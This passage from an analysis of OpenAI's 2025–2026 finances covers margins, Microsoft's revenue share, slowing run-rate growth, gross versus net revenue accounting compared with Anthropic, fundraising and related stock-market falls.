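Sources disagree on whether the gross margin improved. The accounts show a rise from 28 to 43 percent, but The Information reported a fall from 40 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025, when OpenAI had been aiming for 46 percent. The Decoder calls the 33 percent an "adjusted" margin. It implies costs of about $8.8 billion, close to the estimated cost of computing for all users, so the company's internal measure probably includes some computing that the accounts put elsewhere. But for 2024 the internal margin was higher than the one in the accounts, which suggests that OpenAI changed its definition or that one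 of the reports was wrong.

With all marketing included, the margin barely changed, from about −2 percent in 2024 to about −1 percent in 2025. Marketing spending grew faster than revenue. One of Obsolete's readers made a similar point, though they said the two had grown at about the same rate, and asked why marketing would stop growing. If OpenAI has to keep spending this much to win and keep customers, growth by itself won't produce a profit.

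OpenAI's margin on paying users alone, which it calls its compute margin, rose from roughly 35 percent in January 2024 to 52 percent at the end of that year and 70 percent in October 2025, according to Muppidi in *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show*.

### Whether training belongs in the sum

Several of Obsolete's readers argued that training is a running cost of selling AI, however the accounts classify it, because OpenAI can't stop training new models. A factory may produce the same car for years, but an AI model loses customers within months once a competitor releases a better one.

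Altman and Amodei argue that AI companies lose money because they invest in ever larger models, even though each model pays for itself. Epoch AI set out this argument and tested it. Suppose a company spends $1 billion developing a model, and the next year the model brings in $2 billion more than it costs to run. The model has earned back twice its development cost. But if the company spends $5 billion on the next model that same year, it still reports a loss of $3 billion.

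Epoch AI's test case was GPT-5, OpenAI's main model for about four months, from August to December 2025. OpenAI earned about $2 billion in gross profit in that time, but had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the release. GPT-5 therefore did not come close to covering its development costs before its successor arrived, even without counting research from before April. However, some of the $5 billion will also have helped OpenAI build later models, so perhaps not all of it should be counted as a cost of GPT-5.

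Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI roughly broke even in those months after paying staff, marketing and office costs but before research. The accounts make that look optimistic, because Epoch AI had allowed only $0.5 billion for marketing, excluding free users' computing, while OpenAI's marketing costs for the year came to $5.73 billion. Epoch AI's estimate of $15 billion for research and development in 2025 was also about $4 billion too low.

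The yearly accounts are similar. Gross profit covered 13 percent of research and development in 2024 and 29 percent in 2025, which supports Obsolete's argument that revenue is growing faster than research costs. But if revenue and research spending both kept growing at their 2025 rates, and the gross margin stayed at 43 percent, gross profit would not catch up with research spending for more than three years, when revenue would be about $960 billion a year. In practice, OpenAI has to slow the growth of its research spending much sooner to reach a profit.

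OpenAI forecasts $280 billion in revenue for 2030. At a 43 percent margin, gross profit would be $120 billion. To break even, OpenAI would have to keep its combined spending on research, marketing and administration within that amount, which is about 4.5 times what it spent in 2025. That spending could grow by an average of 35 percent a year, compared with 169 percent in 2025.

Whether 35 percent is enough depends mainly on OpenAI's competitors. If Anthropic and Google keep releasing better models every few months, OpenAI will find it hard not to do the same, because customers can switch easily. If progress slows or one company pulls far ahead, the leading models will stay in use longer and have more time to earn back their cost.

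### Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue

Besides charging OpenAI for computing, Microsoft takes 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026). Epoch AI noted that neither company had publicly confirmed the rate. It left the payments out of its margins because they divide the proceeds between two companies and are a poor measure of what AI costs to run. But they still reduce what is left for OpenAI's shareholders. If the $2.6 billion in payments for 2025 is not already in cost of revenue, it lowers OpenAI's margin from 43 to 23 percent.

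Under the old agreement, the payments would have continued until an independent panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence). In February 2026 OpenAI also made Amazon the only outside cloud distributor of Frontier, its platform for managing AI agents. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

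OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement on April 27. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", as Microsoft put it. They stop early if they reach a total cap. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own sales of OpenAI's models. It keeps its license to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive.

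Microsoft did not publish the cap. Reuters (2026) cited a report by The Information that the cap was $38 billion, but could not immediately verify it. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* gives an estimated saving of $97 billion through 2030.

How much OpenAI saves depends on how fast its revenue grows. At 20 percent of revenue, its payments reach the cap once revenue totals $190 billion. If the cap counts payments from the start of 2026, and revenue grows at a steady rate from about $35 billion that year to $280 billion in 2030, OpenAI would reach the cap around the end of 2028. It would then save about $90 billion over the next two years, close to the published estimate. If revenue instead stays at $50 billion a year from 2027 on, OpenAI would reach the cap in early 2030 and save only about $9 billion that year.

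## February to December 2026: revenue growth slows, jumps and stalls

OpenAI's annualized revenue grew slowly in the spring of 2026 and extremely fast in the summer, reaching about $50 billion by the end of September, 2.3 times its level at the end of 2025. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, though the company had planned on more than $60 billion by then.

### The run rate from December to November

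OpenAI entered the year with the $21.4 billion run rate behind Friar's claim, and by the end of February it had passed $25 billion, RTÉ reported. OpenAI has not published a figure for June, but one can be estimated from two later figures that it gave investors. Its run rate grew 77 percent during the third quarter, according to Wheatley's *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (2026). Annualized revenue for September was almost $50 billion, according to a Reuters story published by KSL, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. Dividing $50 billion by 1.77 gives about $28 billion for the end of June.

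*相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差，AI板块遭重创*, a Chinese summary by 鲍 of the Financial Times' reporting, describes the 77 percent as growth over a full year. That can't be right, because it would put the run rate in September 2025 at $28 billion, above the $21.4 billion of that December.

Forlini reported that The Wall Street Journal's sources put the November run rate at roughly $50 billion, about 20 percent below plan.

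| End of month | Run rate | Average monthly growth since the previous date | Run rate needed to triple during 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $21.4 billion | — | $21.4 billion |
| February 2026 | $25 billion | 8 percent | $25.7 billion |
| June | about $28 billion | 3 percent | $37.1 billion |
| September | about $50 billion | 21 percent | $48.8 billion |
| November | about $50 billion | about 0 percent | $58.6 billion |
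| December | — | — | $64.2 billion |

OpenAI's run rate tripled in 2024 and slightly more than tripled in 2025. The last column shows the run rate it would have needed to triple again in 2026. OpenAI nearly kept up with that pace until February, fell 24 percent behind it by June, caught up completely by September and was 15 percent behind in November. To finish the year at $64 billion, it would have to grow 28 percent in December alone, faster than in an average month of the summer.

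In October OpenAI expected to reach a run rate of $70 billion or more by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's reporting, which 董 summarized. If the run rate had grown by the same percentage each month from $50 billion at the end of September to $70 billion at the end of December, it would have reached $62.6 billion at the end of November. The actual figure, $50 billion, was 20 percent lower. The Journal reported the same shortfall, so its sources were probably measuring against the $70 billion target.

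The run rate could have grown somewhat and still been "roughly $50 billion" in both months. A rise from $48.5 billion in September to $51.5 billion in November, for example, would be 6 percent growth in two months. TickerTrends' outside estimate for nearly the same period was 1.9 percent. Both figures are far below the 25 percent that OpenAI had planned.

Even so, a run rate that more than doubles in eleven months is exceptional for a company of this size. You and Bye wrote in August that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by over 100 percent a year. They offered two interpretations of that year's growth at OpenAI and Anthropic. It might be a temporary spurt that began when coding agents became good enough to use, much like the one after ChatGPT's release. Or each new level of ability might open up enough new uses to keep revenue growing at the same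 pace. Two flat months at OpenAI fit the first interpretation better, but they are weak evidence about the industry if OpenAI's customers were moving to a competitor.

### Quarterly revenue and losses

OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter was $10 billion, almost 50 percent more than in the second, as The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* was first to report. The Wall Street Journal saw documents with the losses, and Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, summarized them:

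| 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating loss | Loss as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | about $5.7 billion | — | — |
| Second quarter | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion | 150 percent |
| Third quarter | $10 billion | $10.9 billion | 109 percent |

The first-quarter figure follows from the second, which was 18 percent higher.

These totals agree well with the run rates. Revenue of $6.7 billion a quarter is $26.8 billion a year, between the run rates of $25 billion in February and $28 billion in June. Steady growth from $28 billion to $50 billion would have brought in $9.5 billion in the third quarter, or about $10.5 billion if $50 billion was the pace in mid-September. OpenAI's $10 billion falls between these two estimates.

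OpenAI's loss grew in dollars but shrank relative to revenue. From the second quarter to the third, revenue rose by $3.3 billion and adjusted costs rose by $4.1 billion, from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion. Each additional dollar of revenue therefore came with about $1.24 of additional costs, less than the $2.50 or so that OpenAI had been spending per dollar of revenue. Losses will keep growing as long as costs rise by more than revenue does.

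Landymore gives a larger operating loss for the third quarter, $13.5 billion. The adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion of that, probably mostly pay in shares, which came to about $1.5 billion a quarter in 2025. OpenAI's shares have become much more valuable since then, and the company may also exclude other non-cash items, as it did with Microsoft's computing credits in 2025.

Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million for the same quarter but an adjusted operating margin of 15 percent, equivalent to an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion. Its adjustments therefore removed about $3.1 billion of costs, slightly more than OpenAI's.

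The $13.5 billion is the better measure of whether OpenAI's sales cover its costs. On that basis, OpenAI spent $2.35 for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, down from $2.60 in 2025.

The autumn stall will hardly affect OpenAI's revenue for 2026. If the run rate stays at $50 billion through December, fourth-quarter revenue will be $12.5 billion and full-year revenue about $34.9 billion. In October, Bloomberg's sources expected about $35 billion for the year. Steady growth to a $70 billion run rate by year-end would have added only $2.4 billion to the 2026 total, because most of the extra sales would have come in the last few weeks. The stall matters much more for 2027, which OpenAI would begin at a run rate of $50 billion instead of $70 billion.

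### Why sales jumped in the summer

OpenAI regained momentum with competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and more emphasis on agents, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. The Information's source also credited the newer models and enterprise products.

Friar said the run rate grew 20 percent in July, before GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, so the lower prices, the GPT-5.6 models or the agents must have caused most of the early growth. Growth continued at about the same rate in August and September, and GPT-6 probably contributed in September.

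Price cuts reduce revenue at first, but they let customers afford to leave agents running, which uses many tokens. They can also win customers from a more expensive competitor. These gains come only once, because after customers have switched and started running agents, revenue per token stays low and OpenAI needs another reason for them to spend more.

### Why sales stalled in the autumn

The Journal's sources mainly blamed the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2. In the two months after September, neither individuals nor businesses increased their spending as much as OpenAI had hoped, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the Journal's report. One early tester quoted by Forlini "genuinely hated" parts of the model and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, though he admired GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer.

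A weak model slows revenue growth even if no customers cancel. Suppose a company spends $1 million a month on OpenAI's models and adds a new set of agents that costs another $200,000 a month. If it runs the agents on Claude and changes nothing else, OpenAI loses no revenue but misses 20 percent growth from that customer. That would fit the reports, which describe customers who didn't spend more but not large numbers of customers leaving.

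OpenAI also paused the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in early October because the model did not meet its internal safety standards, 鲍 reported. That left it with one fewer new model to sell than it had planned. No source links the pause to the stall, but if new models drive sales, postponing one should reduce revenue somewhat.

Competition explains less of the stall than the news coverage suggests. Forlini mentions Google's Neon and Amazon's first open model, Ergo. Neon was taking market share on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. But Neon came out in late November and Ergo in December, so neither can have affected October's sales, and Ergo can't have affected November's. Anthropic was the competitor that mattered in those two months.

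### Fifty billion dollars or seventy?

On September 29 Axios reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors the figure was almost $50 billion, and CNBC confirmed the lower figure. Mills explained that the gap came from different ways of counting sales through partners.

Anthropic reports sales through its cloud partners gross, while OpenAI reports some of its own net. Anthropic's partners keep about 16 percent of what customers pay for Claude through them, according to a Reuters analysis. A $100 sale through Amazon's cloud adds $100 to Anthropic's revenue, but would add about $84 if Anthropic reported net.

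Investors wanted to compare the two companies on the same basis, so OpenAI's figure was "grossed up" by adding the rest of what its partners' customers had paid. Reuters wrote that OpenAI had given investors the higher number at a separate event, but according to 鲍, the investors had done the conversion. 董 reported that the investors later concluded they didn't have enough information to do it accurately.

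If OpenAI's partners kept 16 percent of sales, as Anthropic's do, a $20 billion adjustment would require $125 billion of partner sales, 2.5 times OpenAI's entire run rate. Most of the $20 billion must therefore be sales from which OpenAI gets little or nothing. These are most likely Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers, since Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of those sales in April. If a company now spends $100 on such a model at Microsoft, OpenAI receives nothing, but the grossed-up figure would include the full $100.

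On that reading, $70 billion was a rough estimate of what customers spent on OpenAI's models, wherever they bought them. It may help show how popular the models are, but it includes Microsoft's revenue, which OpenAI can't use to pay its computing bills. The quarterly results also support the lower number. A run rate that grew 77 percent to reach $70 billion would have produced more than $13 billion of revenue in the third quarter, but OpenAI recognized $10 billion.

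The same adjustment probably explains an earlier disagreement. News reports had put OpenAI's run rate at about $40 billion at the end of July, but the company's October documents put it at about $30 billion, according to 鲍. The July figure is a third higher, close to the two-fifths difference between $50 billion and $70 billion. You and Bye gave just over $40 billion in late August. They may have relied on the higher July figure, though OpenAI's net run rate would have reached $40 billion by about then if it grew steadily over the quarter. The $30 billion figure is a little low, since 20 percent growth in July would have raised the run rate from $28 billion to $34 billion.

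OpenAI's target for December was also $70 billion, but on the net basis, so meeting it would have required 40 percent more sales than in September.

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, thought the argument missed the main question, which was how much the companies would eventually have to sell to cover their spending and justify valuations above $1 trillion. In 董's account, he compared the fixation on run rates to studying a kindergartner's report card, and accepted both ways of reporting as long as each company was consistent.

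### How much of Anthropic's lead is accounting

Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion in a securities filing on November 2, before its stock market listing. That is $7 billion more than OpenAI's. Converting either company's figure can put the two on the same basis.

Anthropic's revenue is easier to convert than OpenAI's. Reuters found that about half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through cloud partners, which kept 16 percent of that half, or 8 percent of the total. If the proportions were the same in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's net revenue was about $15.6 billion. Converting OpenAI's revenue depends on the September estimate, which added 40 percent.

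| Basis for the third quarter | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As each company reports | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Both net | $10.0 billion | $15.6 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Both gross | $14.0 billion | $17.0 billion | $3.0 billion |

Differences in accounting explain about a fifth of Anthropic's lead if both companies report net, and a little over half if both report gross. The net comparison better measures what each company has available to spend, and it is more reliable because it depends less on guesswork. Even if every dollar of Anthropic's revenue had come through a cloud partner, a 16 percent cut would remove only $2.7 billion, less than two-fifths of the lead.

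Anthropic had taken the lead only in the second quarter, when its revenue grew 144 percent to $11.5 billion. That growth implies first-quarter revenue of about $4.7 billion, a billion less than OpenAI's. In the third quarter the two companies grew at almost the same rate, 47 percent for Anthropic and 49 percent for OpenAI, and Anthropic's revenue stayed at 1.7 times OpenAI's. The gap widened from $4.8 billion to $7 billion, so the several reports that autumn suggesting OpenAI was catching up could be right only about its growth rate.

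The difference in losses is much larger, and gross reporting doesn't explain it, because counting the partner's $16 as both revenue and expense leaves the loss unchanged. In the third quarter, Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million, about 3 percent of its revenue, while OpenAI's was $13.5 billion, or 135 percent. Anthropic's costs may rise sharply later, since its prospectus lists $518 billion in future cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations, according to Axios.

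Sources told Reuters that Anthropic expected its run rate to reach $100 billion by the end of the year. That would be twice OpenAI's $50 billion using the reported figures, or about 1.8 times as much if both companies' revenue were counted on a net basis.

### Raising money and putting off the listing

In March OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, and in June it confidentially filed to list its shares. By September Altman was reportedly saying it was not a wise time to go public, partly because of continuing controversy over AI safety. OpenAI put the listing off until 2027 and went back to private investors.

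| Date in 2026 | Money | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| March | $122 billion raised | $852 billion |
| Early October | about $30 billion sought | about $1.4 trillion |
| By November 10 | first $11 billion of the new round raised | $1.25 trillion |
| Early December | struggling to complete a $20 billion round | lower than first sought |

OpenAI's valuation rose nearly 50 percent between March and November, but its revenue rose faster. Investors paid about $34 for each dollar of annualized revenue in March and $25 in November. Investors seem to have become more cautious about OpenAI before they learned that its growth had stalled.

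They were more enthusiastic about Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in its November listing at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. By December 4 its shares were trading 45 percent above the offer price, which valued the company at roughly $2.2 trillion, or $32 for each dollar of annualized third-quarter revenue. Forlini wrote that Anthropic's success could be a good sign for OpenAI's own listing. It could also make that listing harder, because investors who want to own shares in an AI company no longer have to wait for OpenAI.

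The Information reported in early December that OpenAI's forecast cash burn for 2026 had risen to $45 billion. The forecast is consistent with OpenAI's adjusted losses, which totaled $21 billion in the second and third quarters, an annual rate of $42 billion.

OpenAI had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September, according to 박, so it doesn't need the new round to get through the winter. At the 2026 rate of $45 billion a year, that cash would last almost three years, and the $20 billion from the new round would add a little over five months. But cash burn was only about $8 billion in 2025, so it will probably keep rising. If it doubled to $90 billion a year, the $130 billion would last about 17 months. The $130 billion is also only about a sixth of the $750 billion that OpenAI has reportedly committed to computing through the end of the decade.

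The $130 billion is hard to reconcile with the other figures. OpenAI had about $25 billion in cash at the start of the year and raised $122 billion in March, for a total of $147 billion. To have $130 billion left in September, it could have used only $17 billion in nine months, less than its adjusted losses in the second and third quarters alone. Some of the March money was also conditional and may not have arrived. OpenAI may have borrowed or delayed payments to suppliers, or the total may include investments it could sell quickly. Forlini's source spoke only of $130 billion "on its balance sheet", which could cover more than cash.

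### The share-price falls of October 8 and December 4

OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, so investors who lose confidence in it sell the shares of its suppliers and backers. They did so after the Financial Times' report in October and again after the Journal's in December. The table combines Wheatley's figures for October with closing figures from Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*:

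| | October 8 | December 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | −1.25 percent | −2.4 percent |
| S&P 500 | −0.5 percent | −1.5 percent |
| CoreWeave | −8 percent | −12.2 percent |
| Oracle | −5.5 percent | −9.5 percent |
| Nvidia | −2.9 percent | −7.8 percent |

The October fall was largely a reaction to a change in accounting. Customers were spending just as much on OpenAI's models as they had the day before. But anyone who had taken the $70 billion as OpenAI's own revenue now had reason to doubt that the company could pay its suppliers. Mark Luschini, a strategist at the brokerage Janney Montgomery Scott, complained that investing is very difficult when such an important company is partly a black box.

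OpenAI was only one cause of that day's fall in stocks. The main indexes were already down when trading opened, before the Financial Times published its report, and dpa-AFX's *U.S. Stocks Close Mostly Lower On Spike In Oil Prices* (2026) also cited a jump in the price of oil.

December's news was worse for OpenAI because it concerned actual sales, but investors had many other worries on December 4. Nvidia had reportedly delayed its quarterly filing, and senators had questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the day before about advanced chips that ended up in China. American employers had unexpectedly cut jobs in November, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates the following week. Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and the internet company Cloudflare had unsettled markets that week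 by warning companies to upgrade their encryption quickly.

Nvidia's fall is therefore poor evidence of how much the OpenAI report mattered, and SoftBank's is better. SoftBank's shares were up 15 percent early in the Tokyo session and closed down 7 percent after the Journal's report, a drop of 19 percent from that early level. Tokyo closed hours before the American jobs figures came out, so the figures can't have caused the drop. Oracle and CoreWeave, which have large contracts with OpenAI, also fell more than Nvidia, even though Nvidia had bad news of its own.

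Anthropic's shares rose 4.1 percent that day. Luke Lango, a technology analyst quoted by Kiplinger, thought demand had more likely shifted away from OpenAI than collapsed, because Anthropic's revenue was still growing well. The rise in Anthropic's share price suggests that investors agreed. But its latest quarterly results only run to September, before OpenAI's sales stalled, so they can't show where customers' money went afterwards.

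In its reply, OpenAI said it was still "in the very early stages of realizing the economic potential of this technology". It pointed to its fast-growing advertising business, new opportunities in cybersecurity, and enterprise revenue that had doubled in the third quarter. In November it had more than 100 million paying ChatGPT users. None of this contradicts the Journal's report. The enterprise growth came before the stall, and a large number of subscribers doesn't guarantee growing revenue. A million new customers on the $8 Go plan would add less than $100 million to a run rate that was more than $12 billion below what OpenAI had planned.
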